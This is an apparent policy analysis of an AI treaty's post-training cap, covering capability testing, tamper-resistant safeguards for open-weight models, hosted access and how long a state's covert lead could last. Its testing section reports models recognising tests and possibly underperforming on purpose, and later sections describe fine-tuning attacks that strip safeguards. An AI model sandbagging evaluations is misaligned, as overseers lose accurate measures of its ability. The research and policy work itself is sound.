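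Raising a cap to a level inspectors can easily check doesn't make the permitted models any safer, and this is the best reply to the verification objection. A low cap would still restrain companies that obey the law, and it would give whistleblowers a clear violation to report. But it would reassure rival governments less than an easily checked one, and a government that suspected undetected cheating might start cheating too. Negotiators could keep the low cap and calculate *P* on the assumption that some post-training outside monitored facilities would go unnoticed. If the resulting margin was too small, they would need better detection or stricter limits on chips, because lowering the cap further wouldn't stop a run that nobody could detect.

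### How far tests can justify a margin

Elicitation tests can replace some of the guesses in the inequality with measurements. To estimate *U*, inspectors could give a permitted model better tools and more inference compute, and record how much its scores rise. To estimate *P*, they could post-train the model themselves in a secure facility, using 10²¹, 10²² and then 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is a partial precedent. By the earlier estimate, using the whole allowance for RL would cost at most about $8 million, which an international body could afford for at least the most capable permitted models.

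Longer thinking makes *U* difficult to measure. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) reports that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from extra thinking beyond the amount used in training. Some newer models seem to keep improving. A model that thought for up to 100,000 tokens per task in training might still improve with a million or a billion. If its score is still rising when inspectors run out of budget, they have found only a minimum for *U*.

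Tillman proposes measuring how far and how quickly a model keeps improving when it gets more compute per task than it had in training. Outsiders usually can't measure this precisely because they don't know how much compute per task the developer used. He expects this continued improvement to be strongest in fields such as maths and cybersecurity, where a model can easily recognise partial progress. Cybersecurity is also one of the fields where a treaty would most need a reliable estimate.

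Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models are getting better at telling tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) from tests of capability. The study used 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and models often noticed that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. A model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it, though the study doesn't show that any did. Training the model on the task before testing it would probably make deliberate underperformance harder, but inspectors would still need to check for it.

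A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that post-training can't help it. The model that Sun and colleagues trained went from solving none of its programming puzzles to solving nearly all of them, but only after they changed the training method. Inspectors who tried just one method could have missed this improvement. MIRI also says that tests often predict real-world performance poorly and don't cover how AI systems interact with the wider world.

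Tests are therefore better at showing that a margin is too small than at showing that it is large enough. If inspectors make a permitted model dangerous with 10²² FLOP, the draft's limit of 10²³ is clearly too high, but if they fail with 10²³, a state with better engineers or specialist data might still succeed. Tests also can't measure *A* in advance, because it depends on methods nobody has found yet. Inspectors would have to repeat the tests as methods improved and widen the margin whenever the same compute produced a larger gain.

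The results could also help with enforcement. One of Scher's 28 measures is to test models for unexplained gains in ability. Inspectors who had post-trained the same base model would know roughly how much a given number of FLOP should improve it, and could investigate a declared model that had improved much more.

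## Whether open models can be made resistant to further training

Caps limit how much further training a state may do. Another proposal is to change the models so that the same amount of training achieves less. Governments would permit open release only for models that resist dangerous modification, so a state that secretly trained one would gain little. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and measure it by how much further training it takes to produce an ability that the model's safeguards or missing knowledge had blocked.

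### What a model would have to withstand

Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help someone develop a system that causes such harm;
- someone could modify it to cause such harm;
- someone could modify it to help develop such a system.

Taken literally, the last two conditions rule out every model, because anyone with enough compute can overwrite all the weights. The test therefore needs a limit on the attacker's compute. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) excludes attackers who would use a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, since they could train their own model without safeguards. That makes less sense under a treaty, where a state may be unable to pretrain a new model unnoticed and so has good reason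 to use a lot of compute on an old one. A better limit is the most post-training that a state could do legally or in secret. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, that is at least 10²² FLOP, the amount anyone may use without approval.

The model would have to withstand every kind of modification possible within that budget. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists editing, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and merging alongside fine-tuning, and reports that current safeguards typically fail against these methods. Published copies will also face methods that nobody has invented yet, so their resistance would shrink over time, as the margin under a compute cap does.

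Few developers report even a simple version of this test. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have published results from adversarial fine-tuning before its release.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

Ordinary safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, can fail after a handful of fine-tuning steps. (A step is one update to the weights.) Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build a safeguard that would survive hundreds. Their method, called TAR, works as follows:

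1. Scramble the model's internal response to hazardous text, so that it starts out unable to use the knowledge.
2. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps.
3. Measure how much of the blocked ability the copy has regained.
4. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would regain less, while preserving its performance on ordinary text.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with different simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

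The adjustment in step 4 minimises a weighted sum:

*λ*₁ × (average ability regained after an attack) + *λ*₂ × (loss of performance on ordinary text).

The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness. Tamirisa and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default. As a proxy for hazardous knowledge, they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions that are not hazardous, where guessing would score 25%.

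| Blocked subject | Original model | With TAR | With TAR, after the attacks | Other subjects, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, then 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, then 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, then 60.7% |

An earlier method for removing knowledge from a finished model also brought the biosecurity score down to about 31%, but the attacks raised it back to 65%. TAR looked like an advance, although it lowered scores on other subjects by 10.6 percentage points.

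### How the choice of test changes the result

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the attacks on a public version of the TAR model, five times each, shuffling the training data differently each time. The published scores fell within the range they found, so the original results were genuine. But the most successful run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model. Changing the training software or settings also changed the outcome. Even before any further training, an earlier version of the model scored about 25% when asked the questions in the standard format and over 45% when asked them in another.

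TAR's side effects were also worse than the loss of 10.6 points suggests. The model's score fell from 74% to 5% on a test of school maths and from 55% to 21% on a programming test. It often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

A safeguard's average performance over many attacks is the wrong statistic for a treaty, because a state can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If a safeguard stops 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a state that tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues compare a sound claim of resistance to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe, which means the safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's rating would likewise have to specify the attacker's tools and budget.

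Later work has run into the same problem. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two defences, RepNoise and BECON, scored so that lower is better. In one test, RepNoise scored 16, 44 and 37 in three runs that differed only in their random starting point, while BECON stayed between 24 and 28. On the first run alone, RepNoise would wrongly have looked like the better defence. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to make such comparisons fairer by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks.

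The most discouraging results so far are in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), which tested six defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters over 3,375 steps of fine-tuning. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest training speed on Llama-3.1, the six defended models finished at 0.515 to 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 on one model throughout, but that model was much less capable than the undefended version from the start.

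Zloczower and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that a developer has to choose a defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Their experiment did not include TAR, ran each combination only once, and mainly measured whether models would give useful answers to harmful requests. A state can already remove refusals cheaply, as the test of Kimi K2.5 showed, so it would care more about safeguards that leave the model without the knowledge to answer such requests.

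### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two listed keywords. The stricter version removed all of these, which were 8 to 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

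The filtered models scored far lower on questions about biological threats, with no observed loss on general knowledge, common sense or reading. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. By comparison, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the limit for the best methods of removing knowledge after pretraining at several hundred steps.

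Filtering can be made more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model could match its performance on medical text with a seven-thousandth of the training compute, compared with about a thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. The 7,000-fold gap shows how little medicine the filtered model had learned, but does not mean that teaching it medicine later would be 7,000 times as hard. They also found token filtering about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

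The most hopeful result of 2026 combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine. After every 50 ordinary steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. They then counted how many tokens of medical fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model:

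| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

Suppression did little damage to general abilities, though it weakened the largest model somewhat in biology, the closest subject to medicine. The ratio rises steeply with size, which is encouraging because the models that matter for a treaty are hundreds of times larger. However, the larger models also had more pretraining. Measured as a share of pretraining tokens, the resistance of the suppressed models fell slightly, from 0.017% to 0.010%. (The largest model had a weaker dose of suppression, so the trend isn't clean.)

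Filtering was less durable in biology-specific models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, leaving out proteins from viruses. This reduced performance on viral proteins as intended and barely affected performance on others, but further training restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

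### Measured resistance and a state's resources

The next table converts these results to FLOP using the training formula 6 × *N* × *D*. The times assume that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, run at 35% of their top speed. The figure for the 6.9-billion-parameter model is the largest amount of further training in the experiment, while the figures for the other two are the amounts that restored the lost performance.

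| Safeguard or limit | Further training | Compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering and suppression, 1 billion parameters | 2.1 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2 seconds |
| Filtering text, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 40 minutes |
| Filtering proteins, 3 billion parameters | 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 45 to 75 minutes |
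| Post-training that the draft allows without approval | – | 10²² FLOP | 3 weeks |
| The draft's cap on post-training | – | 10²³ FLOP | 7 months |

The safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* is the most impressive of these for a language model. Testing it took about an eight-hundredth of the compute that the draft would let anyone use without telling an inspector. A government could easily afford to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this would cost less than $100, and a forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the fine-tuning at about $200.

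These models are small, and the comparison would change if resistance grew quickly with size. If a filtered version of DeepSeek-V3 could withstand the same share of its pretraining compute as the 6.9-billion-parameter model did (about 0.06%), restoring the missing knowledge would take roughly 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or four days on 16 H100s, and would still be legal without approval. Retraining would use up the 10²² FLOP allowance only if the safeguard withstood about 45 billion tokens of training, 150 times as many as in the *Deep Ignorance* test.

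Evidence is mixed on how resistance changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that it isn't yet clear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a meaningful barrier to misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much and that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect the training data to be the main obstacle. Their documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That could stop an individual or a small group. A state with its own biologists and classified archives would have much less trouble, though the work might involve more people and so create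 more chances for a leak.

A state may not need to restore the knowledge. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A further safeguard that disrupts the model's internal handling of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can already find the information gains less from the model, but a state's experts may mainly want help reasoning about documents they already have.

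### Abilities that filtering leaves in place

Filtering suits knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for tendencies, such as willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can learn without precise facts. In their tests, models from another project whose developers had filtered out toxic text were not consistently harder to retrain.

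General reasoning and programming are even harder to remove by filtering training data. A model learns them from ordinary mathematics, code and prose, and would be of little use if trained without these. *Deep Ignorance* presents it as a success that filtering preserves general abilities, but RL builds on those abilities. A state could still train a model that knows nothing about pathogens to work through long tasks or write better software.

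None of these experiments used RL as the further training, so it is unclear how much the safeguards would hinder it. They might help where the model never succeeds because it lacks a fact, since RL needs an occasional success to learn from. In laboratory biology, the state would probably have to supply the missing knowledge another way before using RL. In programming and cybersecurity, automatically scored practice can replace much of the missing text. If GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits did come from general software training, removing articles about hacking would not have prevented it.

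The model protected with TAR scored low on cybersecurity after the attacks, but the test used multiple-choice questions about knowledge. A model can fail such questions and still learn to find software flaws by trial and error.

Skill at AI research is the hardest case for Barnett's criterion, which covers any model that someone could modify to help build a dangerous successor. A developer could filter machine learning papers out of the training data, but AI research also depends on programming, mathematics and careful experiments. No safeguard tested in these studies protects against gains in those skills, so a model could pass every existing test of tamper resistance and still fail the fourth condition.

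Some defences try to make harmful training ruin the model. In one of Zloczower and colleagues' runs with such a defence, harmfulness rose from 0.03 to 0.52 while general accuracy fell only from 57% to 50%, so the model was far from ruined. Even if these defences worked, they would depend on some difference between harmful and harmless training. A state that wants a better AI researcher and a company that wants a better coding assistant may train on very similar tasks, so a safeguard that blocked one would probably block the other.

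### Keeping the weights in monitored facilities

If safeguards inside the weights are unreliable, a treaty could restrict access to the weights instead. Under hosted access, a model stays in a monitored facility and people use it over a network. The host can refuse a training job, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Barnett recommends that governments encourage remote access to AI chips instead of sales to small buyers, and the same data centers could hold the models.

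Hosting also makes filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests another approach, which confines the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the network during pretraining so that the developer can later delete that part. The reduced model withstood as many fine-tuning steps as one trained with strict filtering. The developer could publish the reduced model and host the complete one for approved laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also studies ways to control who can use a model's dual-use abilities.

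Closed, hosted models can also be modified, because many companies let customers fine-tune them remotely. Qi and colleagues note that this fine-tuning can remove safeguards and may be difficult to monitor. A host would have to test the resulting model as well as inspect the customer's data.

Hosting restrains the customers but not the host, which is its main weakness for a treaty. A government with power over the facility might be able to copy the weights and train them elsewhere. Under an agreement led by the United States and China, hosted access would greatly reduce the number of states able to cheat, but those two still could. Each would have to verify the other's facilities with the sensors and re-runs described earlier.

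Everyone else would depend on the hosts for continued access, which some governments would refuse to accept. O'Brien and colleagues list other benefits of open weights, including transparency, independent research and less concentration of power. Much of the research on tamper resistance used open models such as Llama and Qwen, and outsiders could not have done it through a company's website.

### Limits on release, and models already public

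A simpler rule would forbid open release above a set level of capability, whatever safeguards the model has. This would avoid the dispute over how many fine-tuning steps a model must resist, but the limit would still need a margin for the most capability that post-training could add. Every country with a capable developer would also have to follow the rule, since anyone could download a model released in one country.

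Barnett argues that caution is needed because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Wrongly withholding a model is also easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, since a developer can release the model later but can't recall it once it's published. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If only a limited group had received the weights, authorities might be able to stop them spreading, but would struggle to prove that no further copies existed.

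Even before a model is released, it is hard to verify that it has been deleted, because training a large model involves many copies of the weights on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. Even if release is banned, other states must therefore rely on the developer's security and its government's good faith.

None of these rules would affect the open models that people have already downloaded. A state planning covert post-training could pick the most capable of these models, or the one with the weakest safeguards. The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit the training of new models to 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used, so later releases might add little to what the state already had. A rule on tamper resistance would help most before the treaty took effect, while developers were still publishing larger models.

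## Whether covert post-training gives a lasting advantage

None of the safeguards tested so far would stop a determined state from secretly training a permitted model further. If a state succeeds, how much it gains depends on its rivals' capabilities and how soon they can match it.

The state's advantage is the gap in ability between its secret model and the best model its rivals may lawfully use. This advantage lasts if rivals need a long time to close the gap, whether by lawful post-training, by leaving the treaty or by stealing the secret model.

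The best model that a cheating state's rivals can lawfully use may be a closed one. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts all existing models, so American companies could keep models that nobody else can download. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points above V3 on the same index, so a state that secretly improved the best open model by that much would still be slightly behind the United States. If the United States cheated, it could start from its closed models and extend its lead.

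### Brief, decisive and growing leads

A lead can matter in different ways:

- A brief lead ends before the state can do much with it.
- A decisive lead may be just as short, but it lasts long enough for one operation, such as breaking into a set of networks, and the effects remain after rivals catch up.
- A growing lead widens because the better model helps the state improve its next model faster than rivals can follow.

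In software security, an attacker may only need to be ahead until the next update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for a web browser after the browser's developers had published a security fix but before users had received the update. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so this is not a case of one state having a better model.

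Gan (2026) distinguishes lag from catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause agreed between two AI powers. Lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. In Gan's main example, a follower with a six-month lag needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Most of the follower's early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

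### Why rivals should catch up

If the state started from an open-weight model, its rivals have the same model and can lawfully post-train it too, which removes part of the advantage. In the earlier example, a permitted model had received only 10²⁰ FLOP of RL on a task. Using the full 10²³ FLOP that the draft allows provided three tenfold increases, each worth the same number of points. A cheater that uses 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the cap, gets a fourth. A rival could therefore get three quarters of the cheater's gain legally, but only if it chose the same task.

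If the state needed only 10²³ FLOP for covert post-training, a rival with the same base model, method and data would need no more. A lasting advantage would therefore have to come from the method or the data, and both can leak, as can the finished model. Barnett's point that a large model's weights fit on an ordinary disk is usually used to warn that dangerous models could spread, but it also applies to a government trying to keep one to itself.

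A rival that detects the cheating can restart its own development. In Gan's model, a government does this if it discovers the cheating in time and recovering its position is worth the extra cost and risk. That would shorten the cheater's lead, but it could also end the treaty and leave the world with two dangerous models instead of one.

### How quickly developers have caught up in the open

The best-documented case is the reproduction of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI released an early version on 12 September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1, with comparable performance, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced* reports that DeepSeek's own tests put R1 level with a later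 version of o1, labelled 1217. If that label means 17 December, R1 followed that version by about five weeks. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs matched o1-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured such gaps on a common scale. For each major open-weight release, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score:

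| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. It also shows that post-training alone can narrow the gap. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot kept Kimi K3's base model and mainly changed the post-training, using substantially more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. That may well have taken more compute than the draft treaty would allow, so lawful rivals might not be able to do the same.

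The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models in October 2026. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

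Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. A covert programme would aim to gain real ability, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

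### Why these lags may mislead

Followers in an open race can use the leader's products, train on their outputs, read its papers and hire its staff. Even when the leader keeps its method secret, as OpenAI did with o1, they learn that the result is possible. Published weights and methods help them more. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* describes a flurry of attempts to replicate R1 after its release, including special teams that Meta reportedly set up to study it. A secret programme would offer rivals none of this help unless it leaked.

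Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. The follower's progress each month is

own research + 0.106 × (leader's ability − follower's ability).

The last term, diffusion, is what the follower learns from the leader. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Without diffusion, and with everything else unchanged, the follower needs about 20 months instead of 12 to catch a leader that has stopped. Nobody has measured the 81%, which follows from the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

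Public release dates can also understate the lead because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His figures show when the first open-weight developer anywhere caught up, but a treaty member would care about how long it would take to catch up itself.

Other differences suggest that a secret lead would be shorter. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep improving. A covert programme with few chips and few researchers would be easier to catch up with. Its rivals might also include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would probably catch up faster than most past followers once their governments allowed them to try.

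We therefore can't assume that the published lags would hold under a treaty. They do show that a new AI method has rarely stayed exclusive for a year when others could see the results and were free to compete.

### Why a secret lead could last

Rivals can't respond to something they don't know about. Using a hidden site would help the state avoid detection, because in Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as violations get smaller. The state could also keep the model's results secret or attribute them to human experts.

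Secrecy also takes away the defenders' head start. In cybersecurity, AISI treats the months between the release of a closed model and the release of an equivalent open one as time for defenders to prepare with the better model. With covert post-training, the potential attacker has the better model first, and defenders may not know they need to prepare. A secret three-month lead could therefore do more harm than a commercial lead of the same length.

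After covert post-training is detected, a rival that has obeyed the treaty may be slow to restart. Its researchers may have moved to other work, and its chips may be in facilities under foreign inspection. Its government also has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to justify breaking the agreement. Barnett lists weak deterrence as one way a treaty could fail, since leaders may be unwilling to punish violations, which in extreme cases would mean using force. But he thinks leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI industry would probably punish violations.

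A cheater that gets caught can keep much of what it gained. Even if it stopped training and handed over its chips, it could keep a hidden copy of the model.

Data may be harder to copy than methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open ones by training continuously on feedback from their users. This argument supports a lasting commercial lead, but it applies poorly to secret models, which have few users and get little feedback. A state could more plausibly gain an advantage from a private set of training tasks, built from classified records or laboratory results, that rivals couldn't easily reconstruct. This would matter most in biology, where computers can't score attempts automatically.

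### A lead that compounds

The most serious argument that the advantage would last concerns models that speed up AI research. Barnett points out that a model able to automate this research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. After a single successful violation, the state could use the model to find better training methods, train a better model, and repeat the process, so its lead would grow while rivals waited.

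Whether this happens depends on two rates. Let *L* be the lead, *b* the extra progress each month as a share of the lead, and *c* the share of the lead that rivals recover each month. Then

monthly change in the lead = (*b* − *c*) × *L*.

Suppose that *b* is 5%. If rivals recover nothing, the lead doubles in about 14 months. If they recover 10.6% a month, the diffusion rate in Gan's example, the lead halves in about a year. The research assistant is the same in both cases, so the argument depends on secrecy as much as on the model's ability.

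The pace of research also depends on chips, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. Gan assumes that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles its pace, so a secret programme with 1% of a leading company's research compute would work at 10% of the company's pace. To match the company, its AI would have to make research ten times as productive. In Gan's model, productivity rises that much only over the whole period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. However, a state could gain ground with a much smaller increase if its rivals had stopped their own research.

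The cheater's rivals would also have a permitted model that could help with research. If that model were nearly as good as the secret one, the cheater's main advantage would be its willingness to break the ban on research. A rival that left the treaty could remove that advantage at once.

There is little direct evidence on how strong the feedback is. In a September 2026 interview, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain said he didn't think the data published by OpenAI and Anthropic were very strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month. He thought this probably meant that they were getting a lot of value from it, but some of them may have switched from ChatGPT. Both companies also have far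 more chips than a covert programme could hide, so even clear acceleration there would not show that a small secret programme could achieve it.

### A worked timeline

The following example measures leads in months of progress at the pace the industry had before the treaty. A state finishes its secret model in month 0, with a lead of four months. Rivals detect it after eight months and take two more to decide what to do and restart development. They make no progress until then, and afterwards they advance at the old pace. If the secret programme advances at a fraction *u* of that pace throughout, the lead lasts

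*d* + *r* + (*L* + *u* × (*d* + *r*)) ÷ (1 − *u*) months,

where *L* is the initial lead, *d* the detection delay and *r* the time to respond. The table varies these assumptions.

| Case | Delay before rivals restart | Lead by then | Catch-up time | Lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state makes one improvement and stops | 10 months | 4 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| The same, but rivals detect it after one month | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months | 7 months |
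| The same as the first case, but rivals need twice as long to catch up | 10 months | 4 months | 8 months | 18 months |
| The state keeps improving its model at half the old pace | 10 months | 9 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| The same, but inspectors stop the programme when rivals restart | 10 months | 9 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| The state keeps improving its model at the old pace | 10 months | 14 months | Never | Indefinitely |

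In the first case, detection and response take up ten of the 14 months. Halving the initial lead would shorten the total by two months, while detecting the model seven months earlier would shorten it by seven. If the state keeps improving its model, earlier detection helps even more, because each month of delay also adds to the lead rivals have to close.

Early detection may still come too late to prevent a one-off operation. In the second case, a three-month operation would end just as rivals restart, four months before they catch up. To stop it, inspectors would have to detect the training run itself, or the target would need defences that work against a model nobody else has seen.

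Gan models how much time a government needs to respond to cheating for the threat of a response to deter it. In his main example, the threat works at an acceptable monitoring cost only if the government has at least 6.89 months to act. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but only 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, because the number of installed chips keeps growing. Cooperation therefore stops being worthwhile for both sides after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If two countries start level, as they would with the same open model, the agreement holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage, so it would fail if three months were enough. The growth in chips also helps an honest country catch a cheater that has stopped, so a lead gained late in a treaty might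 not last as long. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not an estimate.

Catch-up time is the only quantity in the timeline backed by data, and the data come from an open race. They suggest that rivals who know about an improvement and are free to pursue it can usually match it within months. The detection delay is a guess, because the sensor experiments measured how quickly a monitor detects training on a chip it is already watching, not how long a hidden programme would go undetected. The response time is based on arguments about politics, and the claim that a small secret programme's lead would compound is also supported only by argument.

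An experiment could improve the estimate of catch-up time. Two teams would start with the same open-weight model, and one would spend several months improving it at a harmless task without publishing anything. The other team would then be told only that an improvement existed and would try to match it. Repeating the test with the first team's outputs available to the second would show how much of the speed of catching up since o1 came from studying the leader's work.
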